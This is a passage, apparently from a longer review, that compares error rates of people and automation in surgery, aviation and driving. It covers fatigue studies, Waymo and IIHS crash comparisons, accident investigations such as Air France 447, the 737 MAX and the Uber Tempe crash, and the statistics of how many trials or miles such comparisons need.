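| Worse | 11 | 39 |
| No clear difference | 12 | 53 |
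| Better | 1 | 9 |
| Better on some measures, worse on others | 0 | 9 |

Tiredness appeared harmful in 46% of the simulator studies and 35% of the others. With only 24 simulator studies, that gap could easily be due to chance. Counting studies also gives a test of 20 people the same weight as a registry of half a million operations. The simulator studies covered only 460 procedures, or about 19 each, so many would have missed a real effect.

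The studies of real operations used 1,068 outcome measures, and only 134 of them (12.5%) were significantly worse when surgeons were tired. If tiredness had no effect, chance alone would produce about 27 such results. Some of the excess probably comes from sicker patients at night.

Records may miss an effect of tiredness partly because they seldom show who was tired. None of the 110 studies measured tiredness directly, and 86 relied on the time of day. The main comparison in the American registry grouped surgeons who finished a short operation just before midnight and then slept with those who operated until dawn. If substantial sleep loss raised the risk of death or major complication by 30%, but only a quarter of the surgeons who operated overnight lost that much sleep, the average increase would be 7.5%, or about 0.44 percentage points, which is within the registry's interval.

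Deaths and complications are also an insensitive measure of errors, because many patients get pneumonia or a blood clot after an operation that went perfectly. If surgeons' errors caused one in ten of the bad outcomes in the registry, and tiredness made those errors 50% more common, the overall rate of bad outcomes would rise from 5.87% to about 6.16%. Even with half a million operations, researchers could not reliably distinguish that rise from no change. The observers in ROSTERS, who followed junior doctors around intensive care, could detect changes in error rates that a count of deaths would miss.

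Tired surgeons also have protections in a hospital that they lack in a simulator. They can postpone an operation, and an assistant or anaesthetist may notice an error in time. Reijmerink and colleagues suggest that people also try harder when a patient's life is at stake. If so, the surgeon may bear some of the harm, because the extra effort is tiring and may contribute to burnout.

Experience could explain more of the difference. The registry covered fully trained surgeons, whose well-practised movements should suffer less from fatigue than a trainee's. But decisions depend more on attention. Four simulator studies found that tired surgeons did worse at both thinking and handling instruments, and in three of them thinking declined more. Eighteen of the 24 simulator studies tested only instrument handling, whereas real operations also require decisions, so fatigue should have a larger effect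 in real operations. This difference in tasks therefore can't explain why the records show less harm.

Reijmerink and colleagues left out measures of time, partly because a shorter time can mean either learning or carelessness. A study like the one by Bereuter and colleagues in Dresden, where tired surgeons slowed down and stayed accurate, would therefore count as showing no effect.

Experiments can show how tiredness affects a person who has to carry on alone, while the records mostly show how patients fare when hospitals use rotas, assistants and postponements to limit its effects. The American registry is reassuring about that whole arrangement for daytime operations, but it doesn't show that sleep makes no difference to surgeons.

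### Errors on ordinary flights

Airlines use Line Operations Safety Audits to count errors on routine flights, whether or not they cause harm. A trained observer sits in the cockpit and records the crew's errors, what happens after each one, and the problems the crew faces, such as bad weather. Robert Helmreich's group at the University of Texas developed the method in the 1990s. It relies on the airline promising not to punish pilots for anything the observer writes down.

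Ashleigh Merritt and James Klinect summarised the results of thousands of these flights in *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (2006). Crews made at least one error on about four flights in five, and about three errors per flight on average. Roughly a quarter of the errors led to another error or to an undesired aircraft state, such as flying too fast on the approach, and the rest had no further effect.

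Pilots catch many of the errors that have no consequences, but others are harmless and nobody in the cockpit notices them. The share of errors without consequences is therefore higher than the share the crew corrected, although people often describe all of these errors as caught.

These audits show that an accident rate reveals little about error rates. If one flight in five million ends in a fatal accident and crews make three errors per flight, they make about 15 million errors for each fatal accident. An airline could halve its pilots' errors and see no change in its accident record for decades.

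Cockpit audits probably undercount errors. Pilots may take more care when someone is watching, and an observer can't see a wrong assumption until a pilot acts on it. The audits also measure crews working with an autopilot and a flight computer, and alerts from the computer may help them catch errors. Three errors per flight is therefore a baseline for two pilots and their automation together. An engineer who wants to replace one of the pilots would need to know which errors that pilot catches.

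### Waymo's crashes per mile

Driverless taxis provide the best routine records of a machine doing the whole task. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has carried the public in driverless cars since 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to safety data on its website.

American law requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo takes its crash counts from those reports and compares them with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By this comparison, its cars had about 180 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had. The 95% confidence interval for this reduction is about 79% to 85%, assuming the human figure is exactly right.

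Waymo's cars had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58, a reduction of 95%. The small number of crashes widens the interval, which runs from about 85% to 99%. The figure could also change, because Waymo counts a crash in this group only after obtaining a police report that confirms the severity. Researchers would need many more miles to compare deaths alone.

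The reductions vary by type of crash. For crashes that injured someone:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
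| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Vehicle struck after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

(The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's counts but treat the human figures as exact.)

These rates measure involvement in crashes, not errors. They include crashes that the other driver caused and leave out errors that cause no crash, such as drifting out of a lane on an empty street. The company has the least control over crashes in which another car hits one of its cars from behind, which may explain why the reduction is smallest for front-to-rear crashes.

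Front-to-rear crashes make up about 17% of the expected crashes in the table and 53% of Waymo's, even though Waymo's rate of these crashes was almost half below the expected rate. Their share rose because the total crash rate fell by more. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types for automated and human-driven cars, notes that a type's share shrinks if its rate falls by more than the total. Researchers can study the mix without knowing how far the cars drove, but they need the mileage to tell whether any type of crash has become more or less common.

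Waymo staff have published earlier versions of the comparison in a scientific journal. The latest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into 11 types. An earlier paper by Kusano and colleagues covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes. The estimate has hardly changed since then, while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold, so early luck is unlikely to explain it.

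### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The comparison depends as much on the human crash rate as on Waymo's. Police records and traffic surveys give the number of crashes and miles driven in each county where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers keep only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Comparing a company's San Francisco taxis with the average American driver would therefore make the taxis look less safe than they are, while a company that drove mostly in quiet suburbs could make its taxis look safer by using a figure for the whole city.

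NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to police, so Waymo divides the number of reported human crashes by 0.68. This raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. Waymo's rate is 82% lower with the adjustment and 74% lower without it. The national estimate may be wrong for particular cities, but no plausible correction would remove the difference, because the human rate would have to be more than five times too high.

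Comparisons of minor crashes are much less reliable than comparisons of injuries, because people fail to report many minor crashes and the exact share is uncertain. Waymo gives two different figures for the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported, 60% and about 70%, and attributes both to the same NHTSA study.

Comparisons between human drivers and driverless cars can easily go wrong by counting crashes for one and crashed vehicles for the other. If two human drivers collide, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless car company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a driverless car that is as safe as a human driver look over 70% worse.

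The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. The available mileage data are annual averages, so researchers can't tell how much of the human driving took place after dark.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, rather than adjusting the human figures upwards for unreported crashes. They counted a crash if an airbag went off, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

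The researchers first removed hundreds of duplicate reports, along with cases in which the automation was off or no real crash had happened. That left 736 crashes on public roads, of which they judged 22% to be reportable. Waymo's cars accounted for 89, and 64 of those happened with no human driver, over about 50 million miles.

Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. With 64 crashes, the 95% interval for this reduction is about 60% to 76% if we again treat the human rate as exact. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

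In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. They judged that the automated cars were unlikely to be the main contributor to a crash. The 91% figure is closer to an error rate than the overall reduction is.

In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, including those that damaged only property, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the 35% figure may reflect inconsistencies in what people report to the police. If San Franciscans seldom report minor crashes, human drivers there will look safer than they are.

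The study's analysis is independent, but some of its data came from the companies involved. Waymo supplied the mileage, and companies write the crash reports. A company that left out crashes would break federal rules, and IIHS thinks companies report crashes more completely than drivers do.

### Criticisms of the comparison

When the human group is large, the precision of a comparison between automated and human crash rates depends on the number of automated crashes, and adding more human miles barely changes it. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that 89 automated crashes are too few to compare with the 24 million that American drivers had over the same four years, but that difference in size matters little. Sixty-four crashes are enough to rule out a reduction of less than about 60%, provided the benchmark is right. In Austin, IIHS found a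 rate 4% higher than the human one, but Waymo had driven too few miles there for that result to mean much.

A better criticism is that the human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Skye Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that the comparison may not show how the cars measure up to a sober, attentive driver. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers drive.

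An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose impaired and distracted drivers cover 5% of the miles but have 40% of the crashes. The other drivers then have 60% of the crashes in 95% of the miles, so their crash rate per mile is about 63% of the average. Compared with these drivers, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 71% instead of 82%, and the IIHS figure for all reportable crashes would be about 50% instead of 68%.

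Researchers working with the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86% and 90%, against drivers of the latest cars, many of which can brake automatically. Liability claims take some account of who was responsible, so they come closer than crash counts to measuring errors.

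Skye Jacobs also notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars drive mostly on slow streets, lower speeds may explain some of the reduction in injuries. Waymo's benchmark adjusts for this only roughly, because it weights areas of the city rather than individual roads.

Waymo's cars had a higher share of their crashes in the dark than human drivers did. The taxis may do more of their driving in the evening, so without mileage by time of day, nobody can tell whether they drive worse at night.

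### Other driverless cars

Waymo's record doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and Waymo is the only one in the IIHS study that publishes its driverless mileage. Without mileage for Zoox, another robotaxi company, the ten reportable crashes involving its cars don't show whether they crash often or rarely.

An earlier comparison in San Francisco used mileage that companies had reported to California. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover found that driverless cars from Cruise, owned by General Motors, crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. Their benchmark was professional drivers, including people driving for Uber, who are a closer match for a taxi service than the average motorist is.

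The rates in the comparison ranged from 14.1 to 63.9 crashes per million miles, while the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) put human drivers at 4.06. The difference is more likely to come from driving on San Francisco's streets and from company records that include minor bumps than from Uber's drivers being several times worse than other people.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, a free, publicly available driving program, in simulation and on a test track in Michigan. The program showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. Simulated crashes are not equivalent to crashes in police records, but differences in counting could not explain a gap that large. Whether driverless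 cars are safer than human drivers depends on the driving system.

### Reports about surgical robots

Records of surgical robots are much harder to use. The reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed in 2016, and later ones about hip-replacement robots, show what kinds of things went wrong but not how often robots fail, because hospitals don't report every failure and the reports don't record how many operations went well.

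Dividing the number of reports by an estimate of the number of operations can still give a misleading comparison if hospitals report a larger share of one robot's malfunctions than another's. Suppose robot A malfunctions in 200 of 100,000 operations and hospitals report half of those malfunctions, while robot B malfunctions in 100 of 10,000 operations and hospitals report a fifth. The FDA receives 100 reports about A, or one per 1,000 operations, and 20 about B, or one per 500. B's malfunction rate appears to be twice A's, but it is actually five times as high (1% compared with 0.2%).

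Reporting habits also change. Manufacturers must report certain malfunctions, but doctors can usually choose whether to report, and more of them may do so after a lawsuit or a critical newspaper article. A rise in reports can therefore mean that robots are failing more often, that surgeons are using them more, or that people have become more willing to report. The FDA warns against using the reports to calculate how often a device fails.

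Even a complete count would not allow a comparison between robots and surgeons, because when a teleoperated robot injures a patient, the report may not make clear whether the machine moved wrongly or copied a wrong movement by the surgeon. There is also no similar collection of reports for surgery by hand. Surgeons do not have to tell the FDA when they slip with ordinary scissors, whereas a piece falling off a robot's scissors can lead to a report.

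## Accident investigations and the handover of control

Records of routine work show how often things go wrong but seldom show why. After a serious accident, investigators use recordings to reconstruct what people and machines did, sometimes to a fraction of a second. Many of the best-documented accidents happened when automation could no longer handle the situation and a person had to take over at short notice.

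### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The flight computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode in which the software no longer stopped the pilots from stalling the aircraft. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) gives this sequence:

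| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | An alarm sounds. The co-pilot in the right seat takes the controls and soon pulls the nose up sharply |
| 4 seconds | A brief stall warning sounds |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds |
| About 1½ minutes | The captain returns |
| About 2 minutes | The aircraft is falling, with its wings meeting the air at an angle of about 40 degrees |
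| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

The crew needed to push the nose down, but none of them identified the stall. BEA attributes the first sharp pull on the stick to startle, made worse by a lack of practice flying by hand at high altitude. It is harder to explain why the co-pilot kept the nose up. He may have been concentrating on keeping the wings level, which would make the climb a slip, or he may have thought the shaking from the stall meant the plane was flying too fast, which would make it a mistake.

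The design of the aircraft also misled the crew. The computers had detected the inconsistent speeds but displayed no message about them. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the software then treated its other readings as invalid. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by pulling up, which stopped the warning again.

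The aircraft had no learned systems, so the errors were either human or in the specification. The missing message and the silenced warning were specification errors, since the software did what its designers had specified. The blocked probes are harder to classify because they exceeded the certification standard, but the standard did not represent icing at high altitude. Air France had begun to replace the probes, and modified its first aircraft two days before the crash.

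Failing to recognise the stall was a human error, but the pilots' training had a gap that resembles a distribution shift. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, in simulator sessions where they knew a stall was coming. BEA also studied earlier flights that had lost their speed readings. Those crews never used the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed either, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. This makes it unlikely that the accident happened only because these pilots were unusually bad.

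### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s had, and these tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could move part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which the wing met the air.

On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave a false reading on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

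The same aircraft had behaved this way on its previous flight, and that crew kept control by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail. But their defect log entry was incomplete, and nobody fixed the fault, according to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, the Indonesian investigators. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement and start to correct it within about three seconds. MCAS moved the tail surface by 0.27 degrees a second, so a pilot would have about 0.8 degrees to undo after three seconds and the full 2.5 degrees after more than nine.

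The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in the investigation, examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. Boeing's simulator tests with pilots reproduced the unwanted movement but not the sensor failure that caused it. On the real flights, the failed sensor also made the control column shake and set off speed and altitude warnings. The three-second response Boeing assumed falls between the response times to expected stalls (2.0 seconds) and unexpected stalls (4.1 seconds) in the experiment by Landman and colleagues, although the emergencies were different.

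Relying on one sensor was a specification error, and so was Boeing's assumption that pilots, like components, would respond after a known delay. The miscalibration and the incomplete log entry were human errors. Whether the pilots' responses were also errors is arguable. AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) lists poor pilot performance among the causes, but the earlier crew's success shows only that recovery was possible, not that most crews would have managed it.

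The second crash is even harder to classify. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Its crew knew about MCAS and switched off the electric motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. But they were flying so fast that they could not move the tail surface by hand, and after they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed the sensor failure on an electrical defect dating from the aircraft's manufacture. The NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor, and said the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

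### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental automated car belonging to Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the system and take over if necessary. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, as NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows:

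| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
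| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it never used the evidence that something was moving steadily across the road. By default, it also did not predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crossing, although it could predict such a path if it kept classifying the same person as a pedestrian.

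When the system finally predicted a collision, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. After the delay, the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard merely to soften an impact.

The delay probably mattered less than the loss of the tracking history. Uber had limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted force. Even if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before the impact, it would have hit the woman at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. The car lost much more time because it did not keep the tracking history. In Uber's simulation of the crash with later software, which kept that history and allowed for people crossing anywhere, the car began braking more than four seconds before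 the original impact and avoided her.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British test with a dummy also found that the system either avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

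The employee was streaming a video on her phone. She had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond. It named the employee's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

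Discarding the tracking history, leaving out jaywalkers and holding back the brakes were specification errors. The changing classifications could be a training error, if the system had too few examples of people pushing bicycles, or an effect of distribution shift, if it had learned mainly under other lighting or from other angles. Watching the video was a human error, but Uber had made it more likely. Five months earlier, it had cut the employees in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely checked the recordings from the cameras facing the employee.

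### Waymo and school buses

A driverless car avoids a handover inside the vehicle but can still depend on people elsewhere. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, then drove around the front of the bus. US drivers must generally wait for the signals to stop, because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars during the same school year.

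Waymo installed a software correction in November 2025 and recalled the software in about 3,000 cars in December. Austin reported more illegal passes after the correction. The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. In one case that month, a car reportedly stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active, and the worker wrongly answered no.

The remote worker's answer would be a human error, though a designer also chose to let that one answer decide the outcome. In other cases, the software might have failed to recognise the signals because of a training error, or because the bus stood at an angle that was rare in the training data. It might also have recognised the signals but followed a bad rule about when to move off. All of these errors would look the same to a witness by the road. The passes continued after the correction, which suggests that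 it addressed only some of the causes.

Waymo's injury-crash rate leaves out these passes unless the car hits someone.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper that drew mainly on industrial plants. She observed that designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable. But designers also make errors, which cause new problems for the operator. Designers also leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate.

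Operators of an automated plant mostly watch it and take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that people do both jobs badly. Even well-motivated people can't watch for a rare event for much more than half an hour. Physical skills fade without practice, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. After years of monitoring, even an experienced operator may therefore be out of practice when they have to take over. She also noted that the first people to monitor an automated plant had usually learned by running it themselves, and that their successors would not have that experience.

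If an automated system needs help once in 10,000 hours, an operator who works 1,000 hours a year will take over about once in ten years. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable, most operators will never take over in their careers. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

Even if her argument is correct, automation can make a task safer overall. Suppose a system fails 100 times in 100,000 hours and operators mishandle 5% of the failures, causing five accidents. Engineers then reduce the failures to ten over the same number of hours, but the operators, now out of practice, mishandle 30% of them. The number of accidents falls from five to three, although each failure is six times as likely to cause one.

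Air France 447 fits her account of lost practice. The Tempe crash fits her account of monitoring, a problem the NTSB calls automation complacency. The agency cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. The 737 MAX fits less well because MCAS operated only when pilots were flying by hand, so the Lion Air crew were not monitoring an autopilot when the trouble began. Their case is a better example of operators having to deal with designers' errors.

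### Skill loss in airline pilots

Stephen Casner and colleagues tested part of Bainbridge's argument in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, using different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

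This suggests that automation may harm practised movements less than the reasoning around them. It fits the Air France crew's failure to work out what had happened, but not the co-pilot's rough handling of the controls. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. Inattention may have weakened their skills, or they may have been less attentive because they understood less.

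The experiment did not measure skill loss directly, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the same pilots and no comparable group who had flown without automation. Some of the pilots may never have been good at the tasks they found difficult. Sixteen pilots in a simulator are also too few to show how often a crew would fail in a real emergency.

### Colonoscopy after AI assistance

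Doctors perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Some now use AI systems that mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

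| Period and method | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

When the doctors worked without AI, their adenoma detection rate was 6.0 percentage points lower after they had become used to the AI than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If patients were equally likely to have adenomas in both periods, the doctors missed more adenomas in the later one.

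But the researchers did not randomise which doctors got the system, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the fall. Critics pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which could have left doctors busier or more tired. The detection rate with AI was also lower than the rate before AI, whereas randomised trials have usually found that such systems raise detection. That difference could be due to chance, but it could also be because the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time.

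Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have developed a habit of waiting for the computer to mark something, and that habit might disappear after a few weeks without it. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test all of them without it. The Polish result is only moderate evidence of skill loss, but it is a good reason to run that study.

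### The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes

Supporters of automated driving often argue that it could prevent most crashes because human error causes about 94% of them. The NTSB made a similar argument in testimony to the US Senate without citing the 94% figure, linking the large majority of the 36,560 road deaths in 2018 to human error.

The 94% comes from a US government survey in which investigators examined 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. For each crash, they recorded one "critical reason", which was often the last failure in the chain of events. Santokh Singh summarised the results in *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015). Investigators assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the surroundings in 2%, and could not identify it in the rest. Of the driver errors,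 41% were failures to notice something and 33% were bad decisions. Singh warned that the critical reason was not meant to indicate the cause of the crash or assign fault.

Recording only the last failure hides the earlier ones. If a driver notices a pedestrian too late on a badly lit road, the survey records a driver's error, although a street lamp might have prevented the crash. An investigator using the same method would probably attribute the death in Tempe to the employee who looked up too late, so a crash by an automated car would count as evidence for automation.

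Automated cars make errors of their own. Suppose a fleet of them avoids all 94 driver-related crashes in every 100 but causes 30 others. It would have 36 crashes, a reduction of 64%.

An automated car would not necessarily avoid every human error either. Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reanalysed the survey in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (2020). They estimated that only about a third of the crashes resulted purely from failures of perception or from drivers who were incapacitated, for example by alcohol or sleep. Designers could prevent most of the others only by making the cars drive more cautiously than people do, for instance by slowing down when visibility is poor. Waymo's crash records are better evidence of what automation can achieve than the 94% figure, because they count the crashes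 that automated cars have.

### Hindsight and missing denominators

Investigators know the outcome of an accident, which can make an error look more obvious than it was. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care described in a set of cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

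This hindsight bias also affects how people read the Tempe accident. Anyone who knows that the woman died can see a clear warning in the first row of the table. The BEA reduced this bias in its Air France 447 investigation by reconstructing what the pilots could see and hear at each moment. For example, an alert unrelated to the stall had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning, so the cockpit was already noisy.

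Investigators also mostly study disasters, which can make common behaviour look like a cause. If crews skipped a procedure in nine out of ten crashes, but nine out of ten crews who landed safely had skipped it too, skipping it would not distinguish the two groups. In the earlier flights that BEA studied, the crews also left out the emergency manoeuvre and survived, so its omission can't explain the crash by itself.

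An accident report can show that a particular failure is possible, and often how to prevent it, but it seldom gives an error rate. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. One death in 50,000 trips is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 to one in two million. Even that range is unreliable, because investigators counted the trips on this route only after someone had died on it.

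## What a difference in error rates can show

One death is too few to estimate a useful death rate for Uber's Tempe route, and trials of surgical robots have the same problem because they are small. Even in a large study, a machine can have a lower error rate than people without being better at the task, for example because it had easier cases or the people were tired.

### No failures in eight operations

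SRT-H, the Johns Hopkins robot, completed all eight of its gallbladder operations. Suppose a robot fails each operation with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it completes n operations in a row is then:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A robot that fails about 31% of the time has a 5% chance of completing eight operations without a failure, so after eight successes in a row, statisticians would give 31% as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A robot that fails 25% of the time would have a 10% chance of completing all eight.

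Counting tasks instead of operations makes the result look better but adds no information. Each operation has 17 tasks, for a total of 136, and success in all of them gives an upper bound of 2.2% on the failure rate per task. A robot with a 2.2% chance of failing at each of 17 independent tasks would still fail in about 31% of operations. If the tasks are not independent, for example because unusual anatomy makes several of them harder at once, 136 tasks provide less evidence than 136 independent tests would.

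The upper bound also depends on which tasks are counted. Each operation includes eight returns to the starting position, where little can go wrong. Excluding them leaves 72 tasks and raises the upper bound to 4.1%.

If a large number of attempts produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly three divided by that number. Published rates of bile duct injury start at about 0.3% of operations, so a robot would have to perform about 1,000 operations without one to show that its rate was lower. If it injured one patient, it would have to perform about 1,600.

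### How many miles a comparison of road deaths needs

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

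Other goals need far more driving:

| What the cars have to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |

If the cars really are 20% safer, a test with the mileage in the last row has an 80% chance of showing that they cause fewer deaths. A test of 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance. If the cars were only 5% safer, the test would need 215 billion miles to have an 80% chance.

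Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish that self-driving cars were safe by test-driving alone, because 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover even 275 million miles. Waymo's driverless cars have since driven almost that far, which is enough to detect a modest difference in injury rates but far too little to detect a modest difference in death rates.

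These calculations also treat the human rate as fixed, but it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was about 1.2 in 2024.

### Easy and hard cases

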